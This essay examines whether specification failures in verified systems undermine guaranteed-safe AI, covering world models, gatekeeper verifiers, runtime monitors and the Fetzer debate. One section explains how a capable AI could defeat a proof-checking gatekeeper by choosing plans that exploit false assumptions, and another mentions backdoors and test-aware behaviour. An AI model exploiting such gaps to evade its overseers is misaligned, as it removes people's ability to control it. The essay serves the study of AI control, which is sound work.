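# What specification failures in verified systems imply for guaranteed-safe AI

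## What a safety proof covers, and what guaranteed-safe AI proposes to prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. A proof covers every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that are tried. A simple program can check the proof line by line. Some verified systems have still failed because the specification, or an assumption behind it, left out something that mattered.

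Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals to apply formal verification to artificial intelligence, so that a powerful AI could act only where a proof shows that acting is safe. Critics point to past specification failures in verified systems. Whether those failures count against the proposals depends on what a safety proof covers and what it doesn't. Software engineers worked out much of this in the 1990s, using lifts and turnstiles as examples.

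### Requirements, specifications and the world

People who buy a system care about what happens in the world, but software interacts with the world at only a few points. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, based his terms on this fact. A *requirement* is something people want to be true in the world, such as that the lift comes to a floor when a passenger presses the button there. The control software has no direct access to the lift car's position, only some sensors in the shaft and a switch for the motor. So the programmer works from a *specification*, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. In Jackson's usage, a specification may mention only the events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings. The *implementation* is the program, on its computer, that carries out the specification.

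Software that meets its specification produces the intended result only if certain facts about its surroundings hold. In Jackson's lift example, the sensor for a floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the car coasts only 4 inches, the same software still meets its specification, but the car stops 4.25 inches below the floor.

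Jackson developed this picture with Pamela Zave, and Zave places its mature form in their joint paper of 1997, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Write W for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The engineer has to show that

W, S ⊨ R

This means that R holds in every situation where the assumptions W hold and the machine behaves as S demands. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach this as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. Jackson stresses that R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. The argument is incomplete if it needs any fact that W omits.

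### A heated tank

Take a tank of liquid with an electric heater, a temperature sensor and a small controller that reads the sensor once per time step.

- R: the tank never exceeds 50 degrees.
- W: the sensor is right to within 1 degree; the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees per step; it falls when the heater is off.
- S: switch the heater off when the reading reaches 46, and keep it off while the reading is 46 or more.

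The proof shows that if the tank is at or below 50 at the start of a step, it is also at or below 50 at the end. If the reading is 46 or more, S turns the heater off, and under W the temperature falls. If the reading is under 46, the heater may be on, but the sensor is wrong by at most 1 degree, so the true temperature is under 47. It can rise by at most 3 degrees, so the step ends under 50. The next step therefore also starts at or below 50, and the argument repeats for as long as the tank runs. The threshold of 46 leaves no slack, because 46 + 1 + 3 = 50. With a threshold of 47, a reading of 46.9 could go with a true temperature of 47.9, and the step could end at 50.9.

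Writing out the proof reveals two assumptions missing from W. The tank must start no hotter than 50 degrees, and the heater must turn off when the controller sends the signal. A proof-checking program would catch the first omission, because the proof cannot begin without that assumption. The second is easier to miss because "off" is a command in S but a physical state of the heater in W. An engineer who uses one symbol for both tacitly assumes that the relay never sticks.

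If scale builds up on the sensor until it reads 5 degrees low, it shows 45.9 at a true 50.9 degrees. The heater then stays on, and the tank can reach 53.9. The controller has still obeyed S at every step, and the theorem is still true, because it is only the conditional "*if* W, then R". Once W is false, the proof gives no information about whether R holds, so the tank may overheat, or a cold day may keep it cool.

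### Verification and validation

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means showing that the specification and its assumptions capture what people need. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides each into two parts. Verifying a system means checking that the program on its computer satisfies the specification S, and that S satisfies the requirements R given the facts about the world W. Both checks can be objective, and a machine could in principle do them if someone has written S, W and R precisely enough. Validating it means asking whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the world. Easterbrook calls these questions subjective by nature, since two people can disagree about what is true of the world or what the customer wants.

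Validation can fail on either question. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake. The driver wants the brake to release when she is ready to leave, and the engineers specify that it releases when the motor speeds up. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so the system as specified can release the brake of a parked car. This difference between the specification and what people need is a *specification gap*.

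Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to a valid password, on the assumption that authorised people keep their passwords to themselves. The assumption may hold in an office, but with the same software it fails in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. This error is a *model gap*, a difference between the real environment and the *world model* (the mathematical description of the environment that a proof relies on, including its assumptions). Van Lamsweerde adds that some assumptions are more reliable than others. Some are laws of nature, while others are hypotheses that usually hold or expectations about what people will do. In the tank example, the limit on heating per step is close to a law of nature, while the sensor's accuracy is a hypothesis that may fail as the sensor ages.

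### The case against relying on tests

Two papers shaped the proposal to base AI safety on proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only way to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) then named and defined this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The idea has since become a mainstream research topic, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities.

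Both papers are motivated by the limits of testing. Developers mostly assess advanced models by running evaluations and by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this finds real faults, which developers can then fix, but they argue that a clean result is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A model could contain a planted backdoor that testers have no practical way to detect without knowing the trigger. A system might also recognise the test environment and behave well only there.

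They also give a more favorable example, a self-driving car that drives a million miles without the test driver intervening. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and the usual 95% confidence bound is about three failures per million miles. They see a larger problem in that the figure holds only while the roads stay as they were during the test. It would no longer apply if, for example, human drivers learned that the cars always yield and started cutting in front of them.

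So a test result also depends on a W, which nobody has written down. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning in general: learned behaviour depends implicitly on assumptions about the training data and about where the system will be used, and failures often come from those assumptions. This is the most persuasive part of the case against tests. But writing an assumption down does not make it true, which also limits what proofs can offer.

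Tegmark and Omohundro make the more ambitious argument that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may well find that way. Their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. The reasoning is sound for a finite computer that is described exactly. Elsewhere it is weaker for two reasons. It applies only when no proof exists, not when nobody has found one yet. It also depends on the axioms. If the tank's engineers had cautiously assumed a rise of up to 4 degrees per step, R would have had no proof at a threshold of 46, even though the real tank never gains more than 3 and would have been safe.

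### What the proposal would prove

Tegmark and Omohundro's design relies on proofs being quick and mechanical to check, even when finding them takes a vast search. They cite a checker for the Metamath proof system that is 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker. However clever or hostile the AI is, it cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker. They would build such checks into secure hardware, so that a graphics processor would not run a program, and a DNA synthesiser would not start, without a proof of compliance.

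The checker, the hardware it runs on, the specification and the world model all belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that a proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of writing specifications, with help from AI. They admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise and suggest starting with easier goals, such as ensuring that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they call quite easy to specify. That goal is easy to specify, but Easterbrook's care home would satisfy the specification. People want to keep out unauthorised users, and the specification uses valid credentials as a proxy for authorisation.

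Dalrymple and colleagues turn the idea into a general scheme. In their Definition 3.1, a guaranteed-safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They attach three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
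2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of allowing too much.

Only the second condition is something a proof can establish. The first and third are validation, in Easterbrook's sense, on a very large scale.

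The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the system satisfies the specification for all inputs. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The definition also allows an asymptotic guarantee, an estimate that converges on the right answer as the computer runs longer, for cases where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally. Dalrymple and colleagues place bare asymptotic convergence at level 6 on their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least quantify how much it has left uncovered after a finite run.

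An appendix to the paper gives the mathematics, which the tank example can illustrate. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. For the tank, it is "off at 46". A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI will observe. It returns a set because engineers often know the limits of what can happen without knowing the odds. From 44 degrees with the heater on, m allows any next temperature up to 47 and any reading within 1 degree of the true temperature. The specification ψ assigns each policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. For the tank, this is the lowest probability, over everything m allows, that the temperature stays at or below 50. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a range that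 people have declared permissible.

The proof above puts the probability that the tank stays safe at exactly 1. Suppose, more realistically, that the sensor has at most a one-in-a-million chance of straying outside its tolerance on any given day. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is then at most 365 in a million, so the verifier can certify a probability of at least 0.9996 that the tank stays safe all year. This meets the definition of a quantitative guarantee, but it is only as reliable as the one-in-a-million estimate, which has to come from outside the proof.

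A specification in Jackson's sense covers behaviour only up to the machine's boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to cover outcomes, such as whether a person comes to harm, so they include a world model. Their safety specification is therefore closer to a formal version of R than to S. If the scheme works, the proof covers both of Easterbrook's verification checks, from the AI's behaviour to its effects, but it requires a far larger W than a proof about code alone.

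### The gatekeeper

In this scheme, the AI never acts on the world directly. The verifier serves as a *gatekeeper*, a trusted checker that lets the AI's output take effect only if the proof of safety passes. For example, an AI might propose a heating schedule for the tank's next hour along with a proof that, under W, the temperature stays within 50 degrees. The gatekeeper checks the proof and either passes the schedule on or blocks it. Nobody has to know how the AI arrived at the schedule or whether it means well. Engineers can also verify a whole policy once, before it goes into use.

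Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect the world model to be perfect, so they suggest watching for errors in it while the system runs. A *runtime monitor* compares observations with the world model and triggers a fallback when they disagree. If the tank's reading jumps 10 degrees in one step, something in W is false, and a simple backup controller can take over. For a self-driving car, the backup has to bring the car to a safe state, because simply switching off the controller at speed would cause an accident. The monitor will miss some errors. The sensor that always reads 5 degrees low produces an ordinary sequence of readings, and only a second, independent thermometer would expose it.

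They also suggest approving the AI for limited periods, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. With a shorter period, the proof has to cover less of the future.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In formal methods, a safety property requires that some bad state is never reached, such as a tank exceeding 50 degrees. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes a zoo turnstile that needs both kinds. Entries must never exceed payments, and visitors who have paid must be able to get in. A turnstile that stays locked forever satisfies the first requirement but violates the second. No machine can guarantee the second requirement as stated, because a police cordon could also keep a paying visitor out, so Jackson and Zave require only that the machine itself not prevent entry.

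Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "safety" in a broader sense, to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour. One of their examples, which is close to the strict sense, requires a DNA synthesis service to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen. Another requires a medical AI to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. No list of forbidden states captures this second requirement, and the world model for it includes human physiology. So how much a proof would have to assume depends heavily on which property its designers choose.

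### The question

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess guaranteed-safe AI drawing on their long experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls. They divide the engineering of such systems into eight steps and find three of them in the proposal: describing the environment, writing the safety specifications and verifying the result. The steps they find missing include requirements validation and *hazard analysis*, the search for circumstances in which a system could cause harm, which engineers do before they write safety requirements. They acknowledge that the proposal may include these steps implicitly, but they consider them among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of the process and want them made explicit.

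If they are right, the proposal is most detailed about the part of the work that engineers already do best. Verified systems that failed because W was false, or because R left something out, failed in the part that guaranteed-safe AI would have to expand greatly. Yet the proof can still be valid after such a failure, and the fault can lie in an assumption that someone could have read and challenged beforehand. Do these failures count against the proposal?

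## Arguments from principle: a proof is about a model, not the world

Some critics think they can reject guaranteed-safe AI without studying specification failures, because a proof concerns a description of a system and its surroundings, and the world can differ from any description. This argument is more than forty years older than the proposal, and computer scientists and philosophers had debated it thoroughly by 1990.

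### The informal step

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was bound to fail, mostly for a sociological reason. Mathematicians rarely write out full chains of formal logic. They come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and mistakes surface along the way, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. The paper argued that nobody would take such trouble over a program. Its authors imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns some hours later to find the message "VERIFIED" and 20,000 lines of proof, which no colleague will ever read. They thought even this scene fanciful, because the message would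 never appear for a real-life program.

Most of this has aged badly. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that a theorem either follows from its axioms or it doesn't, and that a vote can't settle which. A short program can check the proofs that people don't read. Engineers have also verified real systems. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) describes seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware), as verified in all its functions. Expectations have changed too, and Donaldson (2010) observes that many tools now check narrow assertions, such as that a value stays within a range, rather than the correctness of the whole program.

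Omohundro has blamed the 1979 paper for setting the field back, a claim that is hard to test. The paper was influential, and Lamport later complained that it framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a hopelessly naive kind of verification. But De Millo and his co-authors also observed that nobody had yet verified a working system, so progress was already slow before the paper was published.

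A shorter argument in the same paper has held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and that step cannot itself be formal. De Millo and colleagues thought this self-evident and were dismayed to find it controversial. In the Zave–Jackson formula, a proof can show that W and S imply the written R, but no proof can show that the written R matches what people had in mind.

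Some readers made more of this than the paper did. In the same batch of letters as Pomerantz and Glazer's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, divided software errors into bugs and mistakes in the specification. He found bugs easy to fix, but mistakes in the specification were far more expensive, and neither tests nor proofs could detect them because the program did exactly what its specification required. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 40% of their maintenance time on enhancements for users and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures are suggestive at best, because a user can ask for a new feature even if the old specification was right. Hill also noted that users discover such mistakes very quickly, but quick discovery helps little when a system's first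 serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives a small example of how the informal step goes wrong. A programmer wants a program that factors numbers, and writes the specification "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C". The program is proved correct, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, proves the new version, and gets −1 and −14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 would fix this, but then no program could meet the specification when C is prime. All three specifications are precise and the first two programs have valid proofs, but the programmer discovers the problem only by seeing that the output isn't what they wanted.

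Smith concluded that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal texts agree, and he wanted his colleagues to call it *relative consistency* instead. He added that programmers in practice adjust both texts until they match. De Millo and colleagues had already warned that checking a program against a specification is useful only if the two have independent origins, and that this independence weakens each time somebody edits one to fit the other.

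### The moon over Greenland

Smith worried more about the gap between the model and the world. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. The warning system had not been proved correct, but Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference, because the designers had not thought of the moon. The proof would have shown that the program matched a model of the sky that had no moon in it.

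Smith pictured a computer program on the left, the world on the right, and a model between them. Verification deals with the relation between program and model. He wrote that there was no theory at all of the relation between model and world. Simulation does not help, because a simulation also runs inside a model. Designers could not solve the problem by including everything in the model, since a model is useful only because it leaves most things out. Smith asked his readers to imagine a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. The refrigerator also shouldn't weigh a ton or fling projectiles when the door opens, and the manufacturer shouldn't be held to the temperature clause if the owner puts a running toaster inside. People fill such gaps with common sense, which isn't available when a program is checked against a formal specification.

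Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that a general and completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a machine is a physical cause, he argued, and people learn about physical causes by observation, which never yields certainty.

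Taken literally, the claim that nobody can verify a running program is easy to refute, and *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019) does so in five lines. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program on every machine meets a specification that is true whatever happens. The trick is legitimate, but it also suggests that the word "verified" conveys little to someone who hasn't read the specification.

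Other replies addressed Fetzer's argument directly, and the logician Barwise reviewed them in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. William Bevier and two colleagues argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it stands for is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies all connection between the two is denying that physical science is possible. They gave up the claim to certainty and described their aim as highly accurate prediction. Barwise agreed that verification is applied mathematics and carries its ordinary risks. He thought both sides had confused a model with the thing modelled, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification.

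The dispute was partly about a phrase missing from a quotation. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written that programmers can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" from its text. Barwise quoted the sentence without those four words, and Fetzer criticised the passage without noticing that they were gone. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to restore them. Barwise replied that "environment" is itself ambiguous. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer was right. If he meant a mathematical description of them, which is what W provides, the proof is possible and is as useful as the description is accurate.

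How accurate the description can be depends heavily on what it describes. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, because engineers built the machines and know how they work. He did not have the same confidence in models of a computer's users and surroundings, and wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling those.

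McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, distinguished two kinds of specification and held that people who ignore the difference are "doomed to confusion". His example was a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs: it must not clear an aircraft to land until the one ahead has left the runway. Whether the program obeys this rule is a purely mathematical question. Another specification requires that the aircraft land safely. A proof of that has to assume that the sensors locate the aircraft correctly, the radio works, pilots follow instructions, the aircraft are in order, and nobody is flying in without using the system.

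Fetzer's argument is therefore weakest when the model describes only the computer. It is stronger when the model must also describe things outside the computer, such as pilots and weather, and Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that extend well beyond the computer.

### The argument returns

Since 2024 critics have brought the same reasoning to bear on guaranteed-safe AI, with more attention to practical obstacles. They list five limitations:

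1. Proofs apply to symbols. Engineers may get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's physical behaviour over short periods, but no guarantee about the behaviour itself.
2. The threats that matter most are too complicated to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will mislead nobody, a modeller would have to know who will read it and where they will repost it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.
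3. A perfect model would still need data about the present state of the world. Google researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map fills 1.4 petabytes.
4. AI will help with proofs well before it can help with models and specifications, and an AI able to do the latter may already be dangerous.
5. A proof does not come attached to a machine. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the proof describes the system at the other end, so inspectors would have to keep examining the hardware and the code.

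The limitation about symbols repeats Fetzer's argument, and supporters have conceded it from the start, since the guarantee in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition holds "with respect to" a world model. The points about complexity and data are about difficulty, and they are strongest if a safety proof needs a faithful simulation of bodies and minds. A proof that something stays below a limit may need much less. The proof about the heated tank, for example, did not require simulating the liquid's molecules. Defenders add that physicists already have the laws that govern everyday matter, that engineers have formal models built on them, and that designers can choose systems whose safety they can prove. Sceptics answer that engineers mostly fit their models to measurements and then overbuild to allow for what the models miss. That is true, but this practice has kept a great many bridges standing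 despite bad models.

Half of the prediction about AI has come true, since AI systems have become very good at finding proofs. The difficulty of showing that a proof applies to a physical machine deserves more attention than it gets. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware addresses this difficulty for whoever controls the hardware, but a remote user still has to trust that person.

Another objection rests on the difference between proving that a program resists attack and proving that it harms nothing else. A programmer can prove that her program resists attack using only her own code and the set of all possible inputs. But the program might also send a database server a series of ordinary requests that trigger an undiscovered bug. To prove that it harms nothing else, she would have to describe every way in which every other system can break. She could forbid the program to affect anything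 at all, but then it would be useless.

The tank has the same asymmetry. Proving that it never overheats requires several facts about the liquid and the heater, but proving that the controller never crashes, whatever readings arrive, requires none. A specification for protecting a system from everything can be short and have a small W, while one for protecting everything from the system needs a W that covers everything. The objection is decisive against a proof of general harmlessness, but has much less force against proofs that a system avoids particular harms, each with its own short description.

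Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular library that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said that he quite likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but that its promoters over-claim. Even a small AI model has billions of numerical weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and a tool that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact reaches conclusions about a different system from the one that runs. These problems count against proofs about the inside of an AI, which a gatekeeper that checks only the AI's proposed actions does not need to examine.

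Hatfield-Dodds objected that the gatekeeper scheme itself moves the problem, because its designers must now convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verifier is sound. He would rather they did *threat modelling* directly, asking what could go wrong and why they expect it will or won't. He is right that the problem moves, but whether this is an improvement depends on whether people can inspect the world model more easily than they can inspect the AI, which the talk leaves open. He also likes the idea of having AI write verified software, but he doubts that such software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and he expects people to keep using both.

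### Can a specification of harm be complete?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to turn the complaint about specifications into a theorem. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful and S the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about O before consulting S. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty S removes. Young's result, in this notation, is

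I(O; S) < H(O)

for any external concept with some ambiguity in it, however much data or cleverness goes into the specification.

The difference between the two sides is the uncertainty that remains after consulting S, so the strict inequality means that some uncertainty always remains, in other words, that every specification is incomplete. Information theory alone gives only "less than or equal". For example, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a faithful record of the toss removes all of it. Young gets the strict inequality by assuming that harm is external to any specification and depends on context. Many people will grant that assumption, but it is very close to the conclusion.

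Another problem with reading the result as a limit on safety is that mutual information does not distinguish between forbidding harmless actions and allowing harmful ones, and only the second error makes a specification unsafe. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S) / H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. With 100 equally likely actions, 10 of them harmful, H(O) is about 0.47 bits. A cautious specification that forbids 20 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, scores about 0.57. A looser one that forbids 9 of the harmful actions and nothing else scores about 0.83. The looser specification carries more information about harm, but it allows a harmful action and the cautious one does not.

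Young also proves that a simplified form of checking one's own interpretation of an instruction is NP-complete, and infers that an AI cannot reliably and exhaustively check its compliance with complicated rules. NP-complete problems have no known fast general solution, but when the answer to one is yes, there is a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A gatekeeper requires the AI to supply this kind of certificate. The result therefore counts against an AI that must find the right interpretation quickly and unaided, but it does not affect the checking of a finished proof.

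As an alternative, Young suggests physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach, which would hold whatever its software did, much as a circuit breaker trips on current alone. These limits are attractive, but they are also specifications, written in measurable quantities, and they depend on the hardware that enforces them working.

### What a false assumption costs

A short derivation helps to settle how much the general argument proves. Let A be the event that all the assumptions behind a proof hold, and V the event that the system violates its safety requirement. The proof guarantees that, if A holds, the probability of V is at most e. The assumptions fail with probability d. A violation happens either with the assumptions intact or with at least one of them broken, so

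P(V) = P(V and A) + P(V and not A) ≤ e + d

The first term is at most e by the proof. The second is at most d, because the event it measures can occur only when the assumptions fail.

If e = 0.000001 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.010001, or about 1%. A proof a thousand times stronger lowers the bound by only about one part in ten thousand, and even a perfect proof, with e = 0, leaves it at 1%. Halving d would nearly halve it. Once a proof is this good, nearly all the remaining risk lies in its assumptions, so further work on the proof has little effect.

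The proof may still have been useful. Suppose that without it, engineers could only bound the risk of a violation at 5%, even if every assumption held. Their overall bound would then be 6%, and the proof would lower it to 1%. Fetzer and his successors are right that no proof gives an unconditional guarantee about the world, but they need a further argument to show that a conditional guarantee is worthless. The arithmetic supports that conclusion only when d is large.

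The sum is also pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every broken assumption as a violation. For example, the tank survives a faulty sensor on a cold day. If a broken assumption leads to a violation with probability h, the bound becomes e + hd. A runtime monitor with a good backup controller might reduce h to 0.1 and the bound to about 0.1%.

The same term explains what De Millo and colleagues called the Titanic effect. Designers who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails massively. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for run-time errors because a verified program should not have any. A designer who removes the backup because the proof looks strong pushes h back towards 1, and can easily lose more safety than the proof added.

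A capable AI can also raise d itself. If one in every hundred plans that pass the gatekeeper relies on an assumption that is false in the real world, d is 0.01 for a plan picked at random. But the AI picks the plan, and if it knows of the flaw and wants to exploit it, it can submit one of the bad plans every time. Both d and the bound are then close to 1, and the bound is a *vacuous guarantee*, which is true but useless because no probability can exceed 1. An AI without hostile aims might also raise d if the plans that score best on its task happen to exploit the error. To exploit it deliberately, the AI must know something about the world that its modellers don't, which may well be true of the systems guaranteed-safe AI is meant for. Estimates of d from ordinary engineering do not carry over, because the system being controlled there, such as liquid in a tank, does not search for weak assumptions.

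### Putting the assumptions in writing

Defenders of proof reply that every safety method depends on assumptions, and that proof at least makes people write them down. The evidence from the self-driving car's million miles depended on unwritten assumptions, W, and threat modelling depends on which threats people think of.

Listing a proof's assumptions helps people bound the chance that one fails and find ways to reduce it. The tank proof needed five assumptions: the sensor's accuracy, the limit on heating, the fall in temperature when the heater is off, the starting temperature, and a relay that obeys the controller. If each fails with probability 0.002, the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum, 0.01. Someone checking the list might see that a second thermometer would be cheap, and add one to make the sensor assumption less likely to fail. A large world model needs much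 more reliable assumptions. With a thousand of them, each would have to fail no more than once in a hundred thousand cases to keep d at 1%.

Paulson writes in response to Fetzer that programmers make simplifying assumptions that everyone knows to be false, and that somebody has to address each one, though not necessarily with a proof. Fetzer's argument succeeds only against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary, and the engineers behind seL4 don't think this. They test the code whose correctness the proof depends on, and they validate the verified code by testing that its interface is what they intended.

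As for the size of d, Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* takes up Bev Littlewood's idea that an assessor can estimate the probability that a piece of software is perfect. Rushby lists the hazards to formal verification and proposes relative weights for them. The resulting number is a judgement rather than a proved result, and two assessors may disagree about it.

The list has no entry for an assumption that nobody noticed. The sum over the five entries for the tank omits any sixth that should have been there, and the designers at Thule would have left out the moon. Replying to Smith in *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) remarks that some failures have causes so subtle that only experience brought them to light. Hatfield-Dodds's preference for threat modelling makes most sense here, because threat modelling, like hazard analysis, is a search for missing entries,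 and whatever it finds can be added directly to W.

Attempting a proof can also help with that search. Despite his doubts, Smith thought it very useful, because people who attempt a proof have to spell out their model, and in doing so they often find mistakes that the finished proof would never reveal. The tank example only partly supports his view, since the attempt was sure to expose the missing starting temperature but not the relay.

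## Conservative world models: how a proof can tolerate an inexact model

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI answer these critics with a mathematical argument that a proof can tolerate a wrong model if the model errs on the side of caution. The tank proof already depends on this, because its world model only caps the temperature rise at 3 degrees per step. If the liquid warms by 1.7 degrees in a step, the proof still holds, even though the model doesn't predict that exact rise.

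A *sound overapproximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. A proof about such a model carries over to the real system through two inclusions:

real behaviours ⊆ modelled behaviours ⊆ safe behaviours

The verifier proves the right-hand inclusion, that everything the model allows is safe. If the left-hand inclusion also holds, everything the real system does is safe too, even if the model allows behaviours that the real system never produces. No proof about the model can establish the left-hand inclusion, so the reply does not close the model gap. But it does mean that engineers don't need an exact model, which nobody can build. They need a model that includes everything the real system does, which is sometimes achievable.

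A model can be sound without being precise. A safety proof might need only a forecast that the tank will be under 50 degrees at noon, and a more precise forecast, such as 43.2 degrees, would probably be false. A model can also be sound if it describes states coarsely. Dalrymple and colleagues require that whenever one real state can lead to another in one step, the model allows a move from the coarse description of the first to the coarse description of the second. Suppose the tank's model records only whole degrees, rounded down. The liquid can go from 44.9 degrees to 47.9 in one step, so a model that allows moves from 44 up to 47 is sound, but one that stops at 46 is not.

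The two inclusions carry over claims about every behaviour from the model to the real system, but not claims that something is possible. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for systems that combine software with physical motion, with a separate symbol for each kind of claim: [α]P means that P holds after every run of the system α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run. A model that allows a rise of 10 degrees per step has a run in which the tank goes from 35 to 45 in one step, but the real tank has no such run. An overapproximation can therefore show that the tank never overheats, but not that it ever gets warm enough to be useful.

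### Between unsound and vacuous

Suppose the tank's temperature can rise by up to 3 degrees per step, but the engineers don't know this and have to assume a maximum rise of r degrees. Since the sensor can be wrong by 1 degree, their proof holds if the heater switches off at a reading of 49 − r.

| Assumed maximum rise | Switch-off reading | Real tank stays under | Can a process that needs 45 degrees run? |
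|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 51 | Yes, but the tank can pass 50 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | Yes |
| 5 | 44 | 48 | Sometimes, depending on the sensor's error |
| 10 | 39 | 43 | Never |

All four proofs are valid. The one that assumes a rise of 2 degrees uses an unsound model, so the tank can overheat even though the theorem holds. Assuming a rise of 10 degrees makes the model sound and the tank safe, but nobody who needs 45 degrees can use it. With an assumed rise of 30 degrees, the heater would switch off at 19, so in a room at 20 it would never come on and the guarantee would be vacuous.

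If the model is too wide, the process fails on the first day and its operators complain, but if it is too narrow, the process works well until the tank overheats. The people who run the system will therefore usually press the engineers for a narrower model, and there is no opposing pressure until an accident happens.

Engineers can ease this trade-off by measuring the heater, which lets them replace 10 with 3, or by making the controller read the sensor more often. If they keep the bound of 10 degrees per original step but take readings ten times as often, the liquid can warm by at most 1 degree between readings. The heater can then stay on until the reading reaches 48.

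Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have sketched how the same method might work in biology. They say a modeller could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. The modeller would take every protein that the virus's genes code for and every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. They admit that this would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The check covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a poison could pass.

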